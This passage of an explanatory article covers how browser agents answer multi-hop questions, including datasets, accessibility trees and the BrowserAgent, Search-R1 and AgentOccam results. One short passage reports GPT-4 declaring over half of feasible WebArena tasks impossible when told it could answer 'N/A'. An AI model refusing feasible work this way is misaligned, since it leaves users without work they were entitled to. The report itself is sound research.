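# Browser agents on multi-hop questions: how language models search, read and click through web pages, and where they fail

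## Multi-hop questions, browser control and the accessibility tree

A browser agent is a language model that operates a web browser. Software converts the current web page into text and gives it to the model. The model replies with one command, such as clicking or typing a few words, and the software carries it out in a real browser and sends back the resulting page. Consumer browser agents arrived in 2025, including Perplexity's Comet in July and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in October (Vardanyan, *Building Browser Agents*, 2025). People use them to shop, plan trips and look things up.

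A *multi-hop question* requires combining two or more facts, usually from different pages. Finding each needed fact or page is a *hop*. These questions are harder than ones a single page can answer, because the agent often cannot know which page it needs second until it has read the first. If it misreads the first page, it will then search for the wrong thing, even if it searches well.

### Bridge and comparison questions

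Much of the vocabulary for multi-hop questions comes from HotpotQA, a collection of about 113,000 questions that Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. One of their examples of a *bridge question* is "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader has to find out that the singer is Thom Yorke before looking up his birthday. Yorke, whom the question does not name, is the *bridge entity*. A *comparison question*, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?", names both of its subjects. The reader can look them up in either order and then compare the results.

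Small changes in a question's wording can remove a hop. Yang and colleagues give the example of two rock bands, Iron Maiden from Britain and AC/DC from Australia. Answering whether both bands come from the same country requires the articles on both, but the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer which of the two comes from the UK.

The two forms also differ in how hard the pages are to find. Yang and colleagues first gave their baseline model ten paragraphs per question, including the two right ones, and its answer matched the reference exactly on 43% of bridge questions and 49% of comparison questions. When the model had to draw on the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million, its score fell to 20% on bridge questions and 44% on comparison questions. They explain that a comparison question usually contains both names, so a search on its words finds both articles,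 whereas a bridge question contains no words that a search engine could match to "Thom Yorke". The model could search only once, using the question as written. A browser agent can search again with the name it has just found, which is a large part of the reason for giving a model a browser.

Three other collections turn up regularly in tests of browser agents:

- **2WikiMultiHopQA.** Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated 192,606 questions from templates, using Wikipedia and its database counterpart Wikidata. Some mix the two forms: which film has the director who was born first, *La La Land* or *Tenet*?
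- **MuSiQue.** Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) chained existing one-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops.
- **Bamboogle.** This is a set of 125 two-hop questions, which people wrote by hand. According to *OptiSet* (2026), Wikipedia holds the evidence for them, but typing the question straight into a search engine often fails to bring up the right answer.

A question that appears to need several hops can sometimes be answered in one. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reports a manual check of 100 HotpotQA bridge questions, each with its ten paragraphs, in which only 27 needed more than one hop. Another 35 could be answered in one hop because the wrong paragraphs were weak distractors. For example, if the answer must be a city and only one paragraph mentions a city, a reader can answer without identifying the bridge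 entity. Such shortcuts should be rarer on the open web, where many pages mention cities.

Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue to try to stop models from skipping hops. They suppose that a model gets any one hop right with probability *p* when it has the previous answer and *r* when it does not. The model succeeds with probability at most *p*ᵏ if it works through all *k* hops, and up to *r* if it jumps straight to the last one, however long the chain is. With *p* at 0.9 and four hops, the full route has about a 0.66 chance of success, so a model with an *r* of 0.7 would do better by skipping the reasoning. They therefore wanted *r* to be smaller than *p*ᵏ. To test for this, they deleted the previous answer from each sub-question and discarded the chain if a trained model could still answer.

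One question that survived the filter is what currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died. He died in Belfast, which is in Northern Ireland, where the currency is the pound sterling. The filter makes questions less readable. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) uses only the two-hop questions from MuSiQue and remarks that many of the longer ones are unnatural and hard even for people to follow. *ConRAG* (2026) counts three or four hops in 1,165 of the 2,417 answerable validation questions, or nearly half.

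All four collections began as sets of questions about Wikipedia. To test a browser agent on them, researchers can discard any paragraphs that came with the questions and give the agent access to Wikipedia itself. The agent then has to work from web pages instead of paragraphs.

### How a page becomes a tree

A web page reaches the browser as HTML, a text file of nested tags. The browser parses the file into the Document Object Model, or DOM, a tree of objects that represents every element, attribute and piece of text on the page. From the DOM it builds a second tree, the *accessibility tree*, for assistive technologies such as screen readers, which read a page aloud to people who cannot see it. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, lists four properties for each object in this tree: a name, a description, a role (what kind of thing it is) and a state, such as whether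 a checkbox is ticked. Mozilla Hacks' *How accessibility trees inform assistive tech* adds that the tree often records what a user can do with an element, such as follow a link or type into a field.

The Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* gives the example of `<button>Post Comment</button>`. In the accessibility tree, this element has the role "button", the name "Post Comment" and the state "focusable", meaning that a keyboard user can move to it.

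Chromium's *How Chrome Accessibility Works* deliberately simplifies the conversion, describing it as one accessible object for each DOM node. The tree that an agent receives is usually much smaller, because it leaves out many of the wrappers and styling hooks in modern pages that mean nothing to a screen reader. Vardanyan, whose company sells a browser agent, shows a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML. Its accessibility tree snapshot has two lines, one for the heading and one for the text box. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and all of that text adds to the cost of running it, agent builders adopted a format that others had designed for blind users.

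Most lines in an accessibility tree have a self-explanatory role, such as link, button, textbox or heading. A *StaticText* node holds plain text that the agent can read but not operate. On a shop page, for example, the product name may be a link and "Add to Cart" a button, while the price between them is StaticText.

The software also puts a number, called an *element identifier*, in front of each node. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) used this scheme in *WebArena*, a set of self-hosted websites for testing agents. They point out that it lets an agent pick an element from a list instead of having to point at it. The numbers are valid only for the current state of the page. In one published run, the Wikipedia search box is element 333 on the landing page and element 1133 on the results page, so an agent that reuses the old number will miss the box.

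### A sentence in pieces

That run comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose *BrowserAgent* is a small model that answers questions by browsing an offline copy of Wikipedia. Their appendix also contains a run on the question of who fathered the Princes in the Tower, the two boys who disappeared in the Tower of London in 1483. It is a one-hop question, but the page text shows a difficulty that every hop shares. Without the web address that follows each link, the relevant part of the observation reads:

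```
[3655] link 'Richard of Shrewsbury, Duke of York'
[2285] StaticText 'These two brothers were the only sons of King'
[3656] link 'Edward IV'
[2287] StaticText ' and '
[3657] link 'Elizabeth Woodville'
```

On screen, this is an ordinary line of prose with two names in link colour. The accessibility tree splits it across several nodes, so no single line contains the fact. The statement starts in a StaticText node that ends after "King", continues in a link, then in a second StaticText node that holds a single word, and then in another link. The node identifiers jump from the 3600s to the 2200s and back, so the model has to rely on the order of the lines to piece the sentence together. It also has to recognise that "these two brothers" are the princes in the question.

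The breaks come from hyperlinks, because each link is its own node and splits the text around it. Yu and colleagues merge neighbouring text nodes to make pages more readable, but this doesn't help where a link stands between them. On Wikipedia, links tend to fall on the names that matter. This is true by design for HotpotQA's bridge questions, because Yang and colleagues chose each pair of articles by following a hyperlink from the opening paragraph of one to the other. The tree therefore tends to split sentences at the bridge entity.

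The element number attached to the name partly makes up for this. If the question had been when the princes' father was born, the agent could have reached his article with one click on element 3656. In the actual run, the model put the pieces together correctly and answered "King Edward IV".

### One action at a time

The run took three steps. The first *observation* (what the model receives at one step) was a landing page with a search box. The model reasoned that searching was the quickest way to find the article, typed "Princes in the Tower" into the box and pressed Enter. The next observation was a list of results, with the right article at the top and one about a skyscraper hotel in Yokohama below it. The model clicked the right article. On the third page, it found the sentence above and gave its answer.

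At each step of a run, the model receives an observation, reasons about it and takes one action, which leads to a new observation. The full record of a run is its *trajectory*. The model chooses from the commands that Zhou and colleagues introduced with WebArena, and Yu and colleagues use nearly the same list.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `click [id]` | Clicks the element with that identifier |
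| `type [id] [text]` | Types into a field, then presses Enter unless the model opts out |
| `hover [id]` | Moves the pointer over an element |
| `press [keys]` | Presses a key combination |
| `scroll [direction]` | Moves the page up or down |
| `new_tab`, `tab_focus [index]`, `close_tab` | Opens, switches to or closes a tab |
| `goto [url]`, `go_back`, `go_forward` | Opens an address or moves through the browsing history |
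| `stop [answer]` | Ends the run and submits the answer, or "N/A" if the model thinks the task impossible |

The environment can limit the observation to the part of the page that would fit on a screen, so the agent must scroll to see anything further down. The last command in the table is the *stop action*, and an agent that never issues it eventually uses up its *step budget*, the maximum number of actions it may take. Zhou and colleagues set theirs at 30. They also ended a run early after three invalid commands in a row, or when the model kept repeating the same action on an unchanged page.

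None of the listed commands lets the agent save information, so whatever it learned on the first page has to reach later steps through the text that the software gives it. At each step, the WebArena baseline agents received the task, the current page and their own previous action, but no copy of earlier pages. This is tolerable for finding a price, but on a four-hop question the agent may no longer have the name from the first hop by the time it reaches the third. Yu and colleagues therefore add a list of past actions and information already found.

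The basic design dates from 2021, when Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only browser for *WebGPT*. The model could search Bing, follow links by their identifiers, scroll, and quote passages to support a long answer. Each step began with a fresh context, so the model's only record of its earlier steps was a written summary of the current state.

### Screenshots, and agents without a browser

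Numbered trees are one of three common interfaces. Another is the screenshot, where the model receives an image of the page and replies with a position on it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *OSWorld*, a test of general computer use, mainly around screenshots. The model receives an image of the whole desktop and issues commands such as `click(300, 540)`. The loop is otherwise the same, and ends when the model declares the task done or infeasible or runs out of steps.

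A screenshot shows things that an accessibility tree often lacks, such as layout and which window is on top, but models that rely on screenshots can have trouble clicking in the right place. Xie and colleagues found that the vision models of 2024 struggled to predict precise coordinates. In late 2025, Vardanyan reported a similar problem with calendar widgets, where each date is a square 24 pixels wide. ChatGPT Atlas sometimes needed several minutes to pick a date in that test. Vardanyan is a competitor, and OpenAI had not disclosed how Atlas works internally, but the report agrees with the earlier result.

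Vardanyan lists other places where the accessibility tree fails: buttons without labels, help text far from the field it explains, and pop-up dialogs where the tree doesn't show that the elements behind them are out of reach. To address this, that product uses the tree as its base and adds screenshots where they help. Most of these problems occur in forms and web applications. An encyclopedia article is mostly text and links, so the tree probably works close to its best on multi-hop questions over Wikipedia.

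The remaining interface has no browser. An agent with *search and fetch tools* sends a query and gets back a list of results, then names a page and gets back its text. It cannot click on or type into anything. In the usual pipeline, as Yu and colleagues describe it, a parsing service strips the HTML, and often a second language model summarises what is left. They object that this keeps the agent from exploring a page in depth, and that the extra services are expensive.

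The strength of the objection depends on the question. An agent that can only fetch text will not get a fact that appears only after somebody fills in a form. But fetching is arguably easier when the fact is in the third paragraph of a Wikipedia article, because a parser that returns running prose would deliver the sentence about Edward IV unbroken. A summary is riskier, because the summarising model may drop a name that looks unimportant at hop one but is needed at hop three, and the agent has no way to notice.

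Findings about one interface therefore don't always apply to another. An agent can settle on the wrong person with any of the three interfaces, so evidence about that error should carry over reasonably well. Misclicks and partly read accessibility trees are specific to browsers.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

*Exact match* accepts an answer only if its text equals the reference answer, usually after a script has removed trivial differences in capitalization and punctuation. It takes little computation, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same number, but it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. For the Princes in the Tower question, the reference answer is "Edward IV of England", so the agent's "King Edward IV" scored zero. It would also have scored zero under a looser rule in WebArena, which accepts any answer that contains the reference text.

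A *model judge* is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and checks whether the two answers agree. Yu and colleagues use three such judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and count an answer as right if at least two accept it. Zhou and colleagues use only GPT-4. They compared 40 of its verdicts with their own and agreed with 39. It also made no mistakes on 1,800 machine-generated pairs of dates and durations in different formats. These results are good evidence that GPT-4 can match "2h58min" with "2 hours 58 minutes", but weaker evidence that it can judge harder cases, such as an answer that names the right person but adds a wrong detail.

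Both methods score only the final answer. An agent that traced Billy Giles to Belfast and Belfast to Northern Ireland gets one point for "pound sterling", and so does an agent that guessed the currency from an English-sounding name.

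## BrowserAgent: a small model answers questions by browsing Wikipedia

BrowserAgent, which produced the Princes in the Tower run, also answers multi-hop questions. Yu and colleagues built it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that is small by current standards, at about seven billion parameters. The agent can take up to 30 steps.

### Two bands in three steps

In one published run, the agent answers the HotpotQA question "Were the bands Skin Yard and Ostava from the U.S.?" This is a comparison question, so the agent can start with either band.

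The run began on the landing page. The observation contained a search box with the identifier 333, a checkbox and a few links. The agent had no past actions or stored conclusions. The model reasoned that it had to look up each band separately, then output `type [333] [Skin Yard] [1]`. The final 1 makes the software press Enter.

The second observation was a page of search results. Without the web address, and with the long excerpt cut down, its main lines read:

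```
[743] StaticText 'Results 1-25 of 4,000 for "Skin Yard"'
[1155] link 'Skin Yard'
[750] StaticText '... an American grunge band from Seattle, Washington ...'
```

Element 750 holds the start of the article, including the information box, which gives the band's origin as Seattle. The excerpt has no links, so the sentence isn't split up like the one about Edward IV. The model already had what it needed, so it didn't click on element 1155 to open the article. It stored one conclusion, "Skin Yard was from Seattle, Washington, U.S.", and then typed "Ostava" into the search box, which now had the identifier 1133: `type [1133] [Ostava] [1]`.

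The third observation listed 24 results for Ostava. The excerpt under the first result described an alternative rock band from Bulgaria and gave its origin as Gabrovo. By then, the stored line about Seattle was all that remained of the Skin Yard page in the model's input. The model referred to that line in its reasoning, combined it with the new fact and issued the stop action. It answered that Skin Yard was from the U.S. and that Ostava was from Bulgaria "(not the U.S.)".

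The answer is correct, but it scored zero by exact match because the agent gave both facts without writing "no", the reference answer.

The agent could also have stopped a step earlier if it had happened to search for Ostava first, since one band from outside the U.S. is enough to make the answer "no". More importantly, it never opened an article. It used its full browser only to search for two names and read the excerpts, which an agent with search and fetch tools could have done just as well.

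### What the agent keeps

At each step, the model receives the question *q*, the current observation *o*, the list of past actions *A* and the list of stored conclusions *M*, which Yu and colleagues call the memory. They write the model's response *y* as a sample from the model π:

*y* ~ π(*q*, *o*, *A*, *M*)

The response contains some reasoning, a command and, if the model found something useful, a conclusion between two markers. The software then does the following:

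1. If there is a conclusion, it adds the text to *M*.
2. It reads the command and adds it to *A*.
3. If the command is the stop action, it returns the answer and ends the run.
4. Otherwise, it carries out the command and replaces *o* with the resulting page.

A response without a readable command leaves the page unchanged but still uses a step. The loop returns an answer only after a stop action, so a run that reaches the step limit without stopping returns no answer.

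The model's input doesn't include old pages or its earlier reasoning, so it relies on the conclusions it has recorded, which aren't always good. It is told to record only information that it can use directly to answer the question, but in the Princes in the Tower run it recorded that the results page had a link to an article that was likely to help. That did no harm, but a false conclusion might. The software only adds to the memory, and once the agent has moved on, it can no longer see the page that would expose the mistake.

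*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models from the same Qwen2.5 family to use a search tool instead of a browser, and kept every retrieved passage in the model's input. The model writes a query between two markers, and the software inserts the three best-matching Wikipedia passages below it. The model then continues writing and can search again or give its answer. Keeping every passage avoids the problem of bad notes, but the input grows with each search until it reaches the limit of what the model can read. By contrast, BrowserAgent's input contains one page plus a short list that grows by a line or two per step.

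### Training on GPT-4.1's runs, then on its own

In Yu and colleagues' tests on six question sets, giving an untrained Qwen model a browser lowered its average exact-match score from 0.143 without tools to 0.124. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its score fell from 0.250 to 0.097.

Yu and colleagues therefore ran a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in the same loop and collected about 5,300 trajectories as demonstrations. About 4,000 are for simpler questions from HotpotQA and NQ (Natural Questions, which has mostly one-hop questions), with a limit of six steps. The other 1,300 are for harder HotpotQA questions, with a limit of 30 steps. They then trained Qwen to reproduce GPT-4.1's output, including its reasoning, conclusions and commands. This training, called *supervised fine-tuning*, raised the average score from 0.124 to 0.394.

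Real browsers are slow, which makes it hard to collect thousands of runs. Yu and colleagues ran 64 browsers at once on a 32-core machine and got more than 50 runs a minute, compared with the one or two they report for earlier setups.

In the second round, Yu and colleagues trained the model partly on its own correct runs. The model answered each training question four times, and they kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. For each of these, they chose the correct run with the most steps. They sampled 1,073 of these runs, which made up about a fifth of the second round's training data, and mixed them with 80% of the GPT-4.1 data so that the model would not forget the answer format.

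The BrowserAgent paper prefers the longest run because it treats more steps as a sign of deeper thinking. That seems doubtful, since a wrong turn can also make a run longer. Such a run might still be worth learning from if it shows how to recover, but the paper does not test choosing the longest run against choosing the shortest correct one.

BrowserAgent learned most of what it can do from GPT-4.1. The second round raised the average score only from 0.394 to 0.407. More than half of that gain came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions; the model answered 63 correctly, up from 57. Scores fell slightly on PopQA, another one-hop set, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

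### The comparison with Search-R1

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 without a teacher, using reinforcement learning. The model tries to answer training questions, and training makes the behavior that led to a reward more likely. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer. The questions came from the training sets of NQ and HotpotQA, which are also the two sources for BrowserAgent's trajectories. Over time, the model learned to search more often.

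A Search-R1 run contains both the model's own words and retrieved passages. Jin and colleagues excluded the passages from the training calculation so that the model would learn only from what it wrote. When they left the passages in, one version's average score over seven question sets dropped from 0.431 to 0.343.

Search-R1 is a strong baseline, especially on multi-hop questions. A Qwen model given three passages from a single search on the original question scored 0.058 on MuSiQue and 0.208 on Bamboogle. Search-R1, which can search again after finding the bridge entity, scored 0.146 and 0.368.

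Jin and colleagues trained two versions with seven billion parameters, one from an "instruct" model, which was already trained to follow instructions, and one from a "base" model, which was not. Yu and colleagues compare BrowserAgent only with the instruct version, and the table adds the base version. The first three score columns show exact match, and the last shows the share of BrowserAgent's answers that the judge models accepted.

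| Question set | Search-R1 (instruct) | Search-R1 (base) | BrowserAgent | BrowserAgent (judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.393 | 0.480 | 0.388 | 0.493 |
| PopQA | 0.397 | 0.457 | 0.431 | 0.485 |
| HotpotQA | 0.370 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.561 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.414 | 0.382 | 0.498 | 0.601 |
| MuSiQue | 0.146 | 0.196 | 0.164 | 0.212 |
| Bamboogle | 0.368 | 0.432 | 0.504 | 0.552 |
| Average | 0.348 | 0.397 | 0.407 | 0.484 |

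BrowserAgent scores higher than the instruct version on all four multi-hop sets and on PopQA, and very slightly lower on NQ. Yu and colleagues describe this as an improvement of around 20% on multi-hop questions, and they keep that figure in the 2026 journal version. This is a relative gain. On HotpotQA, BrowserAgent scores 0.458 against 0.370, which is 24% higher but only about nine more correct answers per hundred questions. The relative gain is 20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 37% on Bamboogle and 12% on MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, which has the longest chains, the agent gets fewer than two more questions right per hundred and still gets five out of six wrong.

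BrowserAgent's lead is much smaller against the base version of Search-R1, which beats it on NQ, PopQA and MuSiQue and averages only one point lower. The instruct version is the closer match, because BrowserAgent also started from an instruct model. But someone choosing between a browser and a search tool would want to compare BrowserAgent with the best search agent, and those two are about level.

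### What exact match misses

The judges accepted 48% of BrowserAgent's answers, while 41% passed exact match. The gap was about ten points on NQ, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and about five on the other three datasets. So on roughly one HotpotQA question in ten, most of the judges accepted an answer that failed exact match, as in the Skin Yard run.

The second round of training did not narrow the average gap, which was 7.4 points before and 7.7 after, even though Yu and colleagues used exact match to pick the successful runs. This may be because four fifths of the data still consisted of answers from GPT-4.1, which had not been trained to imitate the reference wording.

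This gives Search-R1 an advantage. It received a reward only when its answer matched the reference exactly, so its training favoured writing "no" over a sentence about Seattle and Bulgaria. Exact match therefore probably understates how well BrowserAgent does in comparison, but we can't tell by how much because the judges did not score Search-R1's answers. Comparing BrowserAgent's 0.484 from the judges with Search-R1's 0.348 by exact match would be misleading, because some of Search-R1's correct answers must also have been marked wrong for their wording.

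The gap was far larger on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where BrowserAgent scored 0.206 by exact match and 0.600 by the judges. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a training signal for the format of answers. That can't be the whole explanation, since the gap was no more than about ten points on any other set for the same trained model. The cause is probably something particular to TriviaQA's reference answers or to how the script compared them.

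The paper reports TriviaQA separately, in an appendix, and leaves it out of the average, which changes which agent has the higher average. Search-R1's instruct version scored 0.610 on TriviaQA by exact match, and with all seven sets included it averages 0.385 to BrowserAgent's 0.378. If the judges are right about TriviaQA, that reversal is weak evidence of how well the agents find facts. But it shows that the choice of question sets and scoring method can change the result by as much as the difference between the agents.

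### Notes and extra steps

Yu and colleagues also removed or changed parts of BrowserAgent to find out what each contributes. They measured exact match on 1,000 questions from each dataset, except Bamboogle, where they used all 125. Scores on samples of this size are somewhat noisy. The finished agent, for example, scored 0.498 on 2WikiMultiHopQA in the main test and 0.457 on the sample.

Without stored conclusions, the agent averaged 0.348 at 30 steps. With them, it averaged 0.392. The score rose on all six sets, which makes it unlikely that the difference is an accident of sampling. (These figures are for the model after the first round of training.)

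As an example of why notes should help, Yu and colleagues ask who is the father of the greatest NBA player of all time. An agent that settles on Michael Jordan and then loses the name may repeat its searches. If so, notes should help most on multi-hop questions, where the agent has a bridge entity to carry forward. But the two one-hop sets, NQ and PopQA, gained between four and five points each, while the four multi-hop sets gained about four on average, and one of them, MuSiQue, gained only two. Carrying a name from one hop to the next therefore can't be the only reason notes help. They may also keep the agent from rereading pages it has already checked.

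Discarding old pages made much less difference by itself. With a budget of six steps, the agent averaged 0.342 when it received only the current page and 0.334 when all the earlier pages stayed in its input. Discarding pages mainly helps by allowing longer runs, since one page and a list of notes will fit into the model's input when thirty full pages would not.

Longer runs, in turn, produced better results. For the fully trained agent:

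| Step budget | Average score | Average steps used |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.343 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 0.380 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 0.407 | 4.3 |

The step limit grew fivefold, yet the agent used less than one extra step per question on average. Most runs ended within a few steps regardless of the limit, so raising it only matters for the minority still going at step six. If that were one run in ten, each of those runs would have used about seven more steps on average. A high limit therefore adds few steps overall and avoids cutting off runs that could have succeeded.

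The exact size of the gain is less certain. On HotpotQA, the score rose from 0.419 to 0.465 when the step limit rose from 15 to 30, but the average number of steps fell from 3.98 to 3.86. A higher limit can lengthen a run but not shorten it, so some of the difference between the two results must come from chance variation between runs, and perhaps some of the improvement in score does too.

With six steps, a three-billion-parameter version averaged 0.284, compared with 0.342 for the seven-billion-parameter version. On MuSiQue, the smaller model scored 0.087, about a third lower than the larger model's 0.131.

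### Did browsing make the difference?

Yu and colleagues present BrowserAgent as evidence that a model should be able to click, type and scroll as people do. But BrowserAgent differs from Search-R1 in several ways besides having a browser.

- **Teacher.** BrowserAgent learned from GPT-4.1's runs. Search-R1 learned from its own attempts.
- **Search index.** Jin and colleagues used E5, a model that finds passages with a similar meaning to the query. The setup instructions from TIGER-AI-Lab, the group that released BrowserAgent, use the search built into Kiwix, a program for reading Wikipedia offline. Kiwix seems to match words, since the second result for "Princes in the Tower" was a hotel called the Shin Yokohama Prince.
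- **Wikipedia copy.** Search-R1 searched passages from a 2018 copy. BrowserAgent had whole articles from May 2022.
- **Memory.** BrowserAgent keeps notes and discards pages, while Search-R1 keeps every passage.

The Search-R1 scores in Yu and colleagues' comparison match the published ones to three decimal places, so they almost certainly come from the original setup rather than a new run on the 2022 articles. Any of these differences could have affected the scores. A newer Wikipedia might even have lowered BrowserAgent's scores, because some reference answers date from years earlier.

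Some of the evidence counts against browsing as the main cause of BrowserAgent's lead. At six steps, BrowserAgent averaged 0.343 and Search-R1's instruct version 0.348, so BrowserAgent leads only when it has more steps. The comparison is uneven, because Search-R1 gets three passages from one action, while a browser agent may have to search, click and scroll to read as much. Still, a search agent could also keep notes and take 30 steps. Yu and colleagues credit the lead to the agent's ability to follow longer chains of reasoning without running out of room in its input, which favors memory as the explanation.

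Without further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 0.257 when it received three passages from one search, but only 0.124 when it had to operate the browser. Training on GPT-4.1's runs removed this disadvantage, but similar training might have improved a search agent just as much.

The runs are also too short to contain much browsing. BrowserAgent averaged 3.9 steps on HotpotQA. Two searches and a stop action take three of those, leaving less than one for opening or scrolling through an article. This estimate is rough, because an agent can reach the second page through a link instead of a second search. But it suggests that many runs look like the Skin Yard one, where the excerpts on the results page were enough to answer the question.

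Some evidence supports browsing. BrowserAgent needed only 5,300 demonstrations, far fewer examples than Search-R1 trained on, and it had no second model to summarise pages. The Princes in the Tower run also required opening an article. But Yu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the browser. That would require giving GPT-4.1 search and fetch tools over the same 2022 Wikipedia, with the same index, memory and step budget, and training the same Qwen model on the resulting runs. Their results do show that a small model can learn to answer multi-hop questions through a browser about as well as a comparable model does with a search tool.

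### From an offline copy to the live web

Yu and colleagues trained and tested BrowserAgent on their offline copy of Wikipedia. Working offline is cheap and keeps the pages the same between runs, but the agent may learn habits that fail on the live web.

In *DR Tulu 2*, released in December 2026, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model by reinforcement learning in offline environments, then tested it on the live web. The agent uses search tools and does not click or type on pages. Training offline worked at least as well as training with live searches. It raised accuracy on the live web from 27.5% to 38.2%, while training with live searches raised it to 35.4%.

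Ai2, the institute behind the project, reports in its announcement, *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, that search fees were $17.52 for offline training and $4,548 for live training. Offline training also cut the average time an attempt spent waiting for search results from 186 seconds to 0.8. The lower costs allowed longer attempts, with up to 150 tool calls each. Ai2 notes that some earlier open agents had trained with as few as ten.

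To build their offline environments, Chen and colleagues had an agent explore a collection of documents and write questions. They then predicted what an agent would search for when answering those questions, and downloaded matching pages from the web once, before training began. This gives the local collection some of the variety of real search results, including pages that look relevant but aren't. When they trained on the same questions with a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, the agent did worse. They also acknowledge that earlier work had found a drop in performance when agents moved from local search to the live web. The good result therefore seems to depend on how they built the collection, and BrowserAgent's environment is closer to the fixed collections that gave worse results.

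The quality of the search engine used in training also mattered. Agents trained with a weaker one searched more persistently and were more accurate on the live web than those trained with a stronger one, likely because an agent whose first query usually succeeds never learns what to do when a query fails. This is another reason to take the switch from E5 to Kiwix seriously when comparing BrowserAgent with Search-R1, although BrowserAgent may have been less affected because it learned mostly by copying GPT-4.1.

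None of this covers how BrowserAgent handles the page itself. In its offline Wikipedia, every article has the same layout, no cookie notice blocks the search box, and nothing has changed since May 2022. Choosing the next search is much the same task on the live web, so that skill should carry over. Finding the right button on an unfamiliar page is a different skill, which DR Tulu 2 never had to learn.

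## AgentOccam: what a simpler page and a shorter action list change

Finding the right button on an unfamiliar page is a large part of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a Reddit-style forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and the admin pages of an online store. Agents can also use a map and an offline Wikipedia. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the accessibility trees of these sites, and it completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks.

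### Which tasks are questions

Some WebArena tasks are questions with a text answer, such as when the user last bought shampoo, or how walking and driving times compare between two places. In others, the agent has to reach a page, such as the one for the best-rated ergonomic chair. In the rest, it has to change something on a site, for example by posting to a forum, deleting a scammer's reviews or editing a file. For the last two kinds, the scoring software checks the page the agent reached or the data it changed.

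The students' results are consistent with a sample of 79 questions and 91 other tasks, so nearly half of WebArena's tasks may be questions. Unlike HotpotQA's questions, most of these concern one user's account or one shop's records. To answer the shampoo question, an agent has to open the order history and then look through individual orders. The tasks closest to multi-hop questions are the 48 that span several sites. In one, the agent finds Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locates them on the map and writes a route into a file on GitLab.

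A few tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, the shop's website gives no phone number, so the right response to a request for it is "N/A". Zhou and colleagues at first told the model to answer "N/A" whenever it believed a task was impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible and completed only 11.70% of all tasks. Without it, GPT-4 completed 14.41%, even though it recognized fewer of the impossible tasks (44% instead of 78%), because the published rates imply that there are only about 36 of them.

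### Six versions of one agent

Ke Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) suspected in *AgentOccam* that much of the difficulty came from the format of the pages and commands given to the model. Language models learn mostly from ordinary text, which contains few lists of numbered page elements and few instructions to hover a mouse. The team used GPT-4 Turbo without further training or worked examples, and changed only what it received and which commands it could give. They re-ran the original WebArena agent on the same model for comparison, then added their changes one by one.

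| Version | All tasks | Tasks on several sites | Tokens per observation | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original WebArena agent | 16.5% | 16.7% | 2,210 | 6.2 |
| Shorter command list | 25.9% | 12.5% | 1,652 | 13.3 |
| Whole page, no scrolling | 31.7% | 14.6% | 3,376 | 12.7 |
| Simpler page text | 37.1% | 16.7% | 2,891 | 12.0 |
| Parts of earlier pages | 38.2% | 14.6% | 3,051 | 8.6 |
| Planning (full AgentOccam) | 43.1% | 14.6% | 2,931 | 9.0 |

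Models read text as word fragments called tokens. Although the final agent's page format is more compact, it reads more tokens per step than the original agent did because it receives whole pages.

The same sequence of changes raised Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 11.6% to 33.7% on a subset of 190 tasks, so the benefit isn't limited to GPT-4. But together the changes did not help with the 48 tasks that span several sites. The original agent completed eight, AgentOccam seven, and the versions in between six to eight. The sample is small, but there is no clear sign that a cleaner page helps an agent carry information from one site to another.

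### Fewer commands

AgentOccam keeps three of the original navigation commands: click, type and go back. It drops hovering, key combinations, all the tab commands, going forward and doing nothing. It also drops `goto`, because the agent was bad at remembering which address led to which page. The agent now chooses from a drop-down menu with one click on the desired option. It also gains a command for taking notes and another for returning to the homepage that lists the available sites.

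This version scored 9.4 points higher than the original agent, the largest gain of any step. Removing commands may not explain the whole gain, because the agent could now also take notes, which it did 194 times.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to the agent wandering less, yet the average run became twice as long. The original agent used `goto` 511 times and hovered 126 times over the whole benchmark. Without those commands, clicks rose from 2,328 to 7,119. The agent issued only 512 stop actions in 812 tasks, so about 300 runs ended without one. It seems to have become more persistent, which helped on balance but left many runs continuing without making progress.

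The next version also removed the scroll command and gave the agent the entire page at once. Yang and colleagues had noticed that the agent often scrolled up and down when it didn't know what to do. The success rate rose from 33.0% to 52.8% on the forum and from 24.4% to 35.0% on GitLab. They acknowledge that many live shopping sites load more products only when the user scrolls, so an agent that can't scroll would never receive them.

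### Merging nodes and rebuilding tables

Accessibility trees often contain the same words twice, once as text and once as the name of something clickable. On WebArena's shop, for instance, the tree has these two lines:

```
StaticText [761] 'My Account'
link [1312] 'My Account'
```

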